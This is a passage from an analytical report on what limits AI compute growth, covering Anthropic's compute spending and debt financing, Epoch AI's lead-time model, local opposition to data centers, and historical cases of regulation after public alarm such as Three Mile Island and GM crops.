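Even that may be too high, because the extra cost does not always reach the user. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, about half of its total computing bill. The company said this computing "costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off its revenue growth (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs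 jumped in the third quarter*). Competition seems to have kept Anthropic from raising its prices, as a company short of chips normally would, and the extra cost reduced its profits instead.

Its quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. A shortage of chips may have contributed, but growth of 144 percent a quarter would not have lasted anyway, and at 47 percent a quarter, revenue still grows more than fourfold in a year.

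Anthropic has responded by signing long contracts. It has committed about $895 billion, or about 13 times its annualized revenue, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Its customers, however, can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic's chief financial officer described the range of outcomes one to two years ahead as "really, really wide" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., 2026). Long contracts weaken the immediate pressure of rental prices and add a delayed one, because a company may have to pay for chips it ordered years earlier and no longer needs. In the delay model, this makes overshoot more likely.

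### Why longer construction slows growth

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in computing would slow because each larger step takes longer to complete. It called the time between planning a project and using the result the lead time, and estimated it for different levels of investment:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
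| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Overall, lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in computing.

Long construction times slow growth because companies don't know how much computing they will need. If they did, they could order earlier. A thousandfold expansion would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn, so investors prefer to fund a smaller step, see how the resulting product sells, and then decide about the next. Even investors with plenty of money have to wait out the construction time at every step.

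OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing when Epoch AI made the argument, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. A trillion dollars' worth is 67 times as much, or 5.3 steps of 2.2-fold each. At one step a year, OpenAI would get there around 2030. But each step adds about 0.34 years to the lead time. If every step has to wait for results from the one before, n steps take roughly

n + 0.17·n² years

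For 5.3 steps this gives ten years, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of about 2035.

The delay depends heavily on how often investors pause for proof. If they wanted proof only after each tenfold increase, the delay would be at most three years, with one for the first increase and up to two for the second. Epoch AI also thought lead times might grow only half as fast, which would halve the delay.

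When growth in a developer's total computing power slows, its training runs can keep growing quickly for a while if it gives training a larger share. Epoch AI expected this to keep training runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two. Once the share cannot rise any further, training runs can grow only as fast as the total. Serving paying users takes the same chips, so heavy use would make developers reach that limit sooner.

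The slowdown has not happened so far. OpenAI's spending on computing is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, both faster than the original calculation assumed. Developers still build the largest sites in under two years, and Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than the current leader, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, until the second half of 2027, but it then expects a return to the trend. The argument could still prove right later, because the longest delays it predicts are in building new chip factories, at a scale of investment that no single developer has reached.

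### Who pays for the next step

Cloud companies have paid for much of the expansion from operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before it invests, but their investment is growing faster than that cash flow. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from mid-2023 to early 2026 and found that capital expenditure was growing about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow about 23 percent. On those trends, the companies' combined investment would exceed their cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already reached that point, while Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. If the trends continued, the five companies would need outside money for 28 percent of their investment a year after the crossing and 48 percent after two years.

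The crossing does not force the five companies to stop, because all of them are profitable and can borrow or sell shares. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* notes that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds. Alphabet's share price fell 6 percent in the month after the share sale, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026), but that is a small drop and the sale may not have caused it. Still, the companies now depend more on outside investors and lenders, who can refuse to fund them.

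Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined how willing outsiders were to lend to Anthropic. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. The paper traced nearly $50 billion of debt for the program, much of which investors arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

A company created to finance chips for Anthropic borrows about $34.5 billion, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of any losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charged 5.75 percent on most of that portion and 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom's promise doesn't cover. Five data-center projects borrowed another $15.2 billion, with Google guaranteeing part of the rent.

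Forkast puts Anthropic's borrowing for chips at $71 billion in two months. The lenders release the chip money in about 16 stages, but each release depends on the delivery of equipment, not on proof that earlier equipment made a profit. This is direct evidence against the lead-time argument's assumption about investors. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit.

The interest rates also allow a rough estimate of the loop's strength. On a five-year loan repaid in equal installments, a rate of 8.5 percent instead of 5.75 percent raises the yearly payment by about 8 percent. With an elasticity of 0.6, that would reduce purchases of computing by about 4 percent. Expensive credit therefore slows purchases only slightly, but a refusal to lend would slow them much more, and lenders can quickly go from charging high rates to refusing loans.

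The case study covers one fast-growing company during a boom, so it provides little evidence of when lenders would refuse to lend. Broadcom and Google earn money from the chips whose financing they support. If demand for AI fell, they would lose sales just as their guarantees came due.

The Information argues the opposite, that capital, not computing, has become the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive of up to $50 billion per gigawatt and puts the total cost by 2030 at nearly $7 trillion. Its panel consisted of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, cloud companies much smaller than Google or Amazon. A shortage of capital may well limit companies like these while the largest developers can still borrow.

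### Revenue that pays for research

Serving users takes chips away from research, but users also pay for more chips, so popularity may drive the reinforcing loop more than it restrains it. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 support this view. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion, which is $1.82 for every dollar the company spent on computing and infrastructure, including for research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the same period.

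The view fits OpenAI less well. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, OpenAI had reported revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. Users may have helped it raise money by showing investors that demand existed, but their payments did not cover its research.

Revenue also cannot immediately increase the supply of chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of xAI's Colossus 2 data center and all of Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The deal transferred computing power from xAI to Anthropic without changing the world's total. Over several years, high prices do increase that total. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026.

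Both views can therefore be right over different periods. Across the industry, rising use restrains research for a year or two, then expands it as new data centers and factories open. For a developer that can outbid its rivals, rising use expands research from the start.

### Why capacity growth slowed after 2023

Growth in new AI computing capacity slowed after 2023 mostly because an initial surge ended. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023 and then settled at a growth rate of about 70 percent a year. If a feedback that strengthens with scale had caused the slowdown, growth should have kept declining as the industry got bigger. Chips also give about 30 percent more computing per dollar each year. Together, these rates imply that computing power would grow 2.2-fold a year, slightly less than the actual 2.5-fold, so there is no shortfall for a feedback to explain.

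Chip supply limited AI deployment for much of 2026, although it did not cause the earlier drop. Rental prices rose that year because customers wanted more chips than suppliers could deliver, so a larger supply would have increased deployment.

The leading developers' growth may also slow. They have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent and quadrupled their capacity every year while the world's total grew 2.6-fold, they would have 80 percent in little more than three years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would then require the whole industry to more than double its investment every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. It considers this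 feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

Chip rental prices will help to identify the cause of any further slowdown. If capacity growth falls while rents rise, chips are still scarce. If both fall, the likelier causes are weak demand, a lack of credit or a lack of powered buildings to put the chips in. At the end of November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that, over one week, rents fell for Nvidia's B300 but rose for the B200 and two older chips. A few weeks of data are not enough to identify a trend, but if rents fell for two or three quarters, chip supply would no longer be the main constraint.

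## Local opposition to data centers

A developer with chips and financing still needs permission to build a data center. Residents have blocked that permission often enough that several organizations now count the cases, including Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs. Data Center Watch's lead analyst, Miquel Vila, described a balancing loop to S&P Global, saying that "as long as the data center expansion keeps growing", the opposition will probably grow too.

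### From a proposal to a refusal

With more data center sites, more people live near one (+). Some of them organize (+) and persuade officials to refuse projects or pause all applications (+). Developers then get fewer sites, or get them later (−).

The growth of local opposition and the cancellation of projects are well documented. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted 833 opposition groups in 49 states at the end of March, up from 396 three months earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) describes how 16 projects ended in the third quarter: local governments formally denied seven and used zoning bans against four, and developers withdrew the other five. It is less certain that opposition slows AI deployment, because a developer may build elsewhere or even go ahead on the same site. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction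 began within weeks, according to Fortune (2026).

Some local governments have restricted data centers before anyone applied to build one there, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026). Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data center across the state line in Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, paused development for six months because developers had approached neighboring towns. Independence County, Arkansas, imposed a moratorium through 2031 to protect its water supply. Each ban also gives other towns an example to copy, which creates a reinforcing loop within the opposition. The pressure might therefore not ease much if construction slowed.

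Opponents also organize early, usually when they hear of a proposal, and construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). A refusal therefore comes before the data center would have drawn any power, which makes overshoot less likely than if people waited for their electricity bills to rise. Because of the same lag, refusals in 2026 will mostly affect how much capacity opens in 2027 and 2028.

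### Who can stop a project

| Who decides | What they can do | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| City council or county board | Refuse to rezone land, ban data centers or pause applications | Weeks to months |
| State utility regulator | Hold up a grid connection or a power line | Months to about a year |
| Governor | Order state agencies to stop issuing permits | Almost at once |
| State legislature | Pass a moratorium | One session or more |
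| Voters | Approve a ban or reject a rezoning | The next election |

Most local moratoriums are temporary and meant to give officials time to write rules on issues like noise and water. The one in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, lasts 18 months. The most important local vote may have been in Loudoun County, at the center of the huge Northern Virginia market. The county's board voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

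New York became the first state to impose a pause on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that bars new hyperscale data centers, the very large kind that cloud companies use, for one year. Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, quote a lobbyist who said the industry worried less about New York than about the precedent. Some state legislators think the order is too weak. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, reported on December 2 that a bill with stringent rules for data centers was on its way to Hochul. If she signs it, developers could face lasting restrictions after the pause ends.

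Maine nearly became the first state to adopt a ban or moratorium on data centers. Data Center Watch describes the state as one House vote short of a ban. Long and Webb report that legislators voted for a moratorium in April and that the bill reached the governor, who did not sign it.

On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on data-center approvals while ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, audited projects. Local opposition was only part of the reason. *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) reports requests for more than five times the grid's record demand. ERCOT had already planned to audit some of the projects, according to *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026). The order did not affect many other projects, according to *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*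 (KERA News, 2026).

The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data center load and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is $0.3 billion per gigawatt, or about 1 percent of what a site costs. The pause was also short, and state environmental regulators were reviewing data center permits again by mid-November (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). If the audit removes speculative requests, the remaining projects may connect sooner.

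Voters have been the most consistent opponents. On November 3, they favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 limits, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed developers. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 20 megawatts, about 2 percent of what the largest AI sites draw.

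These results overstate national opposition, because such measures reach the ballot mainly where opponents have already organized. Ohio alone accounted for 21 of the 40 measures, and nine of the 40 were non-binding. According to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*, 59 percent of Americans oppose AI data centers in their own community, a far smaller majority than the ballot results suggest.

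### Federal proposals and the cost of the grid

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause data-center construction nationwide. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House committee that handles energy, later endorsed a federal moratorium. As of July, however, the idea had little support among congressional Democrats, and some argued it would give China the lead in AI.

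Making data centers pay for the grid they need has wider appeal. Technology companies signed voluntary "ratepayer protection pledges" with the White House in March, promising to buy, bring or build their own power. Most Republicans in Congress support the pledges. Data Center Watch reports that states have considered or adopted binding rules on how utilities divide these grid costs.

These rules would hardly slow AI. If the owner of a one-gigawatt data center had to pay $1 billion for new power lines and substations, that would add 3 percent to the $33 billion construction cost. With an elasticity of demand of 0.6, customers would buy about 2 percent less computing. The rules could also speed up construction by removing one reason to refuse permits. They would not address neighbors' objections to noise, water use or AI itself, and a voluntary pledge may not persuade people who already distrust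 the companies.

### What the counts measure

Data Center Watch counts projects that local opposition blocked or delayed. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives its latest available figures, which cover the second quarter of 2026. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, and Heatmap Pro, the data service of a climate news site, each counted cancellations for the third quarter. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) published Heatmap Pro's count.

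| Period | Compiler | What it counted | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Heatmap Pro | Canceled | – | $130 billion |

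The table's drop from 45 projects to 16 is not evidence that opposition fell, because Relae's count leaves out delayed projects. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that cancellations in Relae's count more than doubled from seven in the same quarter of 2025. Heatmap Pro's value for the quarter is twice Relae's, so the difference between compilers is as large as most of the changes over time.

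Delayed projects can outnumber blocked ones. In Data Center Watch's first report, which covered about two years, opposition had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed $46 billion, according to Crosley (2026), in *The $64 Billion Backlash*. A delay matters less than a cancellation, and the doubling time of capacity shows how much less. If a constant share of projects always opens a time Δ late, and capacity doubles every T months, then the fraction of those projects' capacity that is missing at any moment is

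1 − 2^(−Δ/T)

When T is 9 months, a six-month delay removes 37 percent of the capacity and a one-year delay removes 60 percent. If the delays in that first report averaged six months, the $64 billion would reduce capacity about as much as $35 billion in cancellations.

Announced values are also poor measures of construction. Only about 60 percent of projects disclose one, and a few giant projects can dominate a quarter's total. The 20 projects that Data Center Watch counted in the second quarter of 2025 averaged about $5 billion, while the 75 in early 2026 averaged $1.7 billion. Some of the losses are duplicate applications for a single data center, and refusing one does not reduce construction if the developer gets permission elsewhere.

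It can be hard to tell whether opposition caused a cancellation. Fortune (2026) reported that a developer dropped a 250-megawatt project in Wake County, North Carolina, citing changes to the zoning rules, after residents had protested and petitioned. The protests may have influenced those rules, so opposition could still have been a cause. In other cases, opponents may get credit for stopping a project that had no power supply or no customer.

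According to *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026), the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50 percent of the data centers due in 2026 to open late. The firm listed opposition among the causes, along with power constraints and shortages of grid equipment. SemiAnalysis, which tracks individual sites, disputed the claim that half of American data centers due in 2026 faced delay or cancellation. It agreed that some sites were badly behind, including one that had slipped to 2029, but found others on schedule.

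### How much time opposition has cost

The 25 data center projects that Heatmap Pro counted as canceled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Sightline counted 16 gigawatts due to open in 2026, but many of the canceled projects would have opened later. A fairer comparison is with 2027, when about 30 gigawatts would be due if openings grow with AI's power demand, which is nearly doubling each year. By this rough estimate, the cancellations removed about 14 percent of the capacity that would otherwise have opened (4.7 of 34.7 gigawatts).

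The share of investment cancelled can also be estimated from spending. Heatmap Pro counted $260 billion of cancellations in the first nine months of 2026. The largest technology companies were on course to invest more than $800 billion that year, or about $600 billion in nine months. Cancellations were 30 percent of the combined $860 billion, but this estimate is too high because it compares future projects with present spending. If investment keeps growing by 50 to 60 percent a year, it will be about 2.4 times as large two years later, and the share falls to 15 percent.

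The time-lost formula, with capacity doubling every nine months, turns these shares into delays:

| Comparison | Share lost | Delay if nothing moves elsewhere | Delay if half moves elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 cancellations and capacity due in 2027 | 14% | 2 months | 1 month |
| 2026 cancellations and investment two years later | 15% | 2 months | 1 month |
| 2026 cancellations and investment now | 30% | 5 months | 2 months |
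| Half of all large projects | 50% | 9 months | 4 months |

The last row is an extreme case. TechSpot reports that more than half of the large projects Data Center Watch began tracking in the second quarter were blocked or delayed in that quarter. Many of these were only delayed, and because Data Center Watch looks for opposition, it is likely to find contested projects first.

The most plausible delay is one to two months, and even that may be too high for 2026. Chips were scarce for much of the year, so canceling a site did not reduce computing capacity as long as another building with power could take the chips. To lower the growth rate rather than only delay growth, opponents would have to stop a rising share of projects.

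Construction data indicate that the national effect has been small so far. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reported in October that the moratoriums and cancellations were real but "not the whole story." Earlier in the year, *Data Center Construction Drops Amid Record-Low Vacancies* (Innis, 2026) had reported that project delays caused the first decline in construction in North America's major markets since 2020. Both findings could be true if developers are moving away from the established markets. Record-low vacancies there suggest that a shortage of new buildings, rather than of customers, is holding those markets back, though grid constraints could be causing the shortage as much as local opposition.

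### How developers respond

The simplest response for developers is to try somewhere else. Heatmap Pro found that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 ended in cancellation. If each attempt has an even chance of success and the outcomes are independent, a developer that tries three places has a one-in-eight chance of failing in all of them. If it tries one place at a time until it succeeds and each failure adds six months, its data center will open six months late on average. Applying in several places at once shortens the delay.

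Local decisions on data centers are not fully independent, because towns copy one another and a governor can block projects across a whole state. Counting local refusals therefore understates the importance of statewide moratoriums. New York's moratorium alone has little effect, though. If a state has 3 percent of planned capacity and all of it waits a year, worldwide deployment is delayed by about a week at most.

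Developers can also offer money. A one-gigawatt site costs about $6.7 billion a year in capital, and 1 percent of that, divided among 10,000 households, would give each $6,700 a year. Few towns receive anything like this, and residents may doubt that promised benefits will arrive. In November, voters in Perry, Ohio, decided that developers of the largest data centers must give the community financial guarantees to get certain tax breaks. Money is also less persuasive when people resent how the deal was made. According to Data Center Watch, nondisclosure agreements between developers and local officials have themselves become a grievance, and some states have restricted them.

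Data center operators can address complaints about electricity bills by supplying their own power, but TechSpot notes that on-site gas generation can provoke more opposition. Cooling systems that reuse water can also strain a local supply if the campus is large enough. *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026) reports that a growing group of operators in Texas agreed to Abbott's standards within a week of the order. That was a small concession if it helped them keep access to one of the country's largest markets.

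Developers have also started to fight their opponents in court, and TechRadar reports they have won some cases. They have been slower to campaign for public support. In Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'*, Adam Waitkunas, co-founder of a public relations firm, says the industry is "really behind" in having a strategy for local opposition. He has an interest in saying so, but the ballot results suggest whatever the industry tried before November did not persuade many voters.

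### Is the opposition still growing?

The number of organized opposition groups more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026 but then leveled off, rising only from 833 to 843 in the second. Groups already existed in 49 states, which left little new territory to organize, although existing groups could still gain members. The number of projects blocked or delayed fell by 40 percent in the second quarter, possibly because opponents had become less effective, or because developers had proposed fewer projects or chosen easier sites.

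Other measures kept rising. A single online petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures in the second quarter, about twice the total Data Center Watch counted across all petitions in the first. Signing takes seconds and signers need not live nearby, so this is better evidence of publicity than of strong local opposition. Cancellations are more informative, and by Heatmap Pro's count, the projects canceled in the third quarter were worth as much as those canceled in the first two combined. This is consistent with the fall in newly disrupted projects if developers were now abandoning some of the projects that opponents had delayed in the winter and spring.

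Officials have also become more willing to act. At the start of July no state had paused construction, but by early September New York and Texas both had. Heatmap News' *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) named New Hampshire as the most likely to follow. Its Republican governor supports a moratorium, but the state has almost no data centers, so a pause there would cost developers very little compared with one in Arizona, a major market where the attorney general has called for a pause. At least 15 states had moratorium bills pending, though few were likely to pass soon.

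The opposition seems to have stopped spreading quickly but is still gaining power over what gets built. Permitting has resumed in Texas, which is a reason not to extrapolate the trend too far, since a state that earns money from data centers may prefer setting conditions to keeping them out. A long pause in a major market such as Northern Virginia would justify an estimate higher than one to two months, as would two or three consecutive quarters in which construction starts fall nationwide while chips and credit remain available.

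## Regulation after public alarm

A county board can refuse a data center, but only a law or a regulator with authority over the technology can stop a company from releasing a new model. Such laws and regulators tend to follow a public scare. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which people who expect heavy AI regulation often cite, have more complicated histories than their reputations suggest. Other scares have had no visible effect on the technology involved.

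### American reactors before and after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nearby residents received less radiation on average than people absorb from natural sources in two days. Even so, American utilities ordered no new reactors for decades, which many people blame on the accident and the rules that followed it.

The trouble with this account is that orders had collapsed before the accident. Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), from the statistical arm of the US energy department, lists them by year:

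| | 1973 | 1974 | 1975 | 1976 | 1977 | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors ordered | 41 | 28 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reactors canceled | 0 | 7 | 13 | 1 | 10 | 14 | 8 | 16 | 6 | 18 |

With seven more in 1972, utilities canceled 100 reactors by the end of 1982, and 52 of those cancellations came before 1979.

The energy researchers Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, put more weight on demand. Electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year until the oil shock of 1973, then by around 3 percent. Over ten years, demand nearly doubles at the faster rate but rises by only about a third at the slower one, so utilities need about a third as many new plants. They kept building for a while anyway, and from 1975 to 1984 they had at least 30 percent more capacity than peak demand,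 compared with their usual target of 15 to 20 percent.

When the Energy Information Administration examined the 100 cancellations, lower demand forecasts came up as a reason in about half of them, trouble raising money in 44 and regulation in 37. Regulation was never the only reason. These answers are not entirely reliable, because utilities had an incentive to blame events outside their control. State commissions let them recover their losses from customers only if the spending had been prudent.

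The case for blaming regulation is stronger for reactors that were already under construction. According to AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, American plants finished in the 1960s took about four years to build, while those under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident took up to 17 years and cost far more. Costs in France rose less. Utilities also abandoned more reactors during construction, which costs much more than cancelling a planned one. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) counts 32 such cases between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident.

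But the accident and regulation were distinct causes. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*, written soon after the accident, reported that safety and environmental concerns had already lengthened average construction time from about seven years in 1970 to twelve. Safety rules had been multiplying throughout the 1970s, and the accident led to more of them.

The cost of regulation is also difficult to separate from the cost of borrowing. If a utility spreads its spending evenly over construction and pays 5 percent interest, taking twelve years instead of seven adds 14 percent to the total cost. At 10 percent, the same delay adds about a third. Interest rates peaked at around 20 percent just after the accident, so each month of regulatory delay cost more than it would have a decade earlier.

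*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes about 30 percent of the rise in the cost of the containment building around the reactor between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspections interfering with construction. Safety rules probably account for a larger share, since some design changes also served safety. But most of the increase came after 1987, so the figure is weak evidence about the years around the accident.

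Poberejsky and Gex give the largest estimate of the Three Mile Island accident's effect: without it, the United States would have had about 200 more reactors. They compared American reactor construction with a weighted mix of other countries whose construction had followed a similar path before 1979, and attributed the later gap to the accident. The estimate is hard to accept because the reactors under construction in 1979 had been ordered years earlier. A comparison based on construction would miss the earlier collapse in orders, and so would attribute to the accident a decline that was already coming.

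Public opposition had some effect of its own. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) found that reactor construction slowed worldwide after the much worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986, mainly because of longer delays in democracies. The slowdown was greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves, which suggests that rival industries helped turn fear into policy.

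The most likely explanation is that weak demand ended the boom in reactor orders, and that regulation and high interest rates made the remaining projects financially ruinous. Public alarm then helped keep the industry from recovering. Utilities had stopped buying reactors before the scare, so this case doesn't support a forecast that a scare will stop a technology customers are eager to buy.

### Genetically modified crops and mobile phones

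Genetically modified (GM) crops are a better test because the same products faced different rules on two continents. In 1996, American farmers began planting soybeans that tolerate weedkiller. The beans saved them work, regulators treated the resulting food much like any other, and the food carried no GM label. By 2004, these varieties covered 85 percent of American soybean land.

In Europe, each new genetically modified (GM) crop needed European Union approval, and national governments voted on it. After years of assuring people that beef was safe, the British government had admitted in 1996 that mad cow disease could kill them, so many Europeans no longer trusted officials on food. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own brands. In June 1999, five governments declared that they would block new approvals, which was enough to stop the process. No law imposed this moratorium, but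 the EU approved no new GM crop or food through this process between October 1998 and May 2004.

Europe resumed approvals under strict rules on labeling and tracing, yet farmers there still grow only one GM crop, a type of corn, mostly in Spain. But the area planted with GM crops worldwide grew from under 2 million hectares in 1996 to about 190 million in 2019, and Europe imports large amounts of GM soybeans for animal feed. The moratorium did have one effect abroad. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a GM wheat for North America, partly because farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan.

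A health scare about mobile phones did not noticeably slow their adoption in the United States. In January 1993, a Florida man said on a popular television show that his wife's phone had caused her fatal brain tumor. Phone companies' shares fell, and newspapers covered the story for weeks. The number of American subscribers, which had grown by 46 percent in 1992, grew by 45 percent in 1993 and 51 percent in 1994.

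| Case | Who benefited most | Who could stop it | Alternative | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Utilities, while demand grew quickly | Federal and state regulators | Coal, or building less | No orders for decades |
| GM crops in Europe | Seed companies and some farmers | A minority of governments | Ordinary crops | Almost no planting, large imports |
| GM crops in the US | Farmers | Regulators, who seldom did | Ordinary crops | 85 percent of soybean land in eight years |
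| Mobile phones | The people who used them | Hardly anyone | Landlines | No visible slowdown |

Four well-known cases suggest that public alarm is most effective at slowing a technology when a regulator already has to approve each product and the people who are afraid get little from it. An existing approval requirement also lets the regulator respond faster. After Three Mile Island, the federal regulator stopped issuing operating licenses for ten months without waiting for a new law. The four cases can't be used to estimate the probability that alarm will slow a technology.

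Like mobile phone users, AI users benefit directly from the technology and would miss it. Unlike with mobile phones, many of the people who fear AI expect to lose their jobs because other people use it. In the United States, no agency has to approve a general AI model before its release, so public alarm has to influence elections and legislatures before it can lead to regulation.

### From concern to votes

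Americans became more worried about AI soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In Pew Research Center surveys from 2021 and 2022, 37 to 38 percent said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. The share rose to 52 percent in 2023, then stayed at 50 or 51 percent for two years while use of AI climbed. In a simple balancing loop, concern would have kept rising with use.

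Opinion about the speed of AI development is more lopsided. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research group at the University of Chicago. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, while 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

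A worried public changes policy only if politicians gain by responding. There is good evidence that they can gain this way after an accident. Fallout from Chernobyl landed unevenly across Sweden, depending largely on the rain. *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents* (Mehic, 2023) found that voters in places with more fallout were more likely to support the Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988. The shift came mainly from people who followed local news closely.

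The American midterm elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, are harder to interpret. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI's effects on jobs, electricity bills and children, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

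Hashim is probably right. Voters who are asked about an issue by name tend to say it mattered, and this question combined AI with data centers. Neither party had a clear advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Democrats did very well in the election, but that is only weak evidence that voters rewarded opposition to AI.

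Public alarm may still produce AI laws, because politicians act on what they believe won the election. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas about how companies test and monitor their models. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in the first months of 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. Such a law would give American regulators the kind of authority that European governments had over GM crops.

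President Trump would have to sign it, however. By WilmerHale's count, Democrats won 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need 34 House Republicans and 12 Senate Republicans to join them. Hashim thinks the defeat might persuade Trump to sign, but admits that nothing is certain. Hearings don't need a signature and will come sooner, but they slow a company only if it changes its plans to avoid embarrassment.

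### What the laws require

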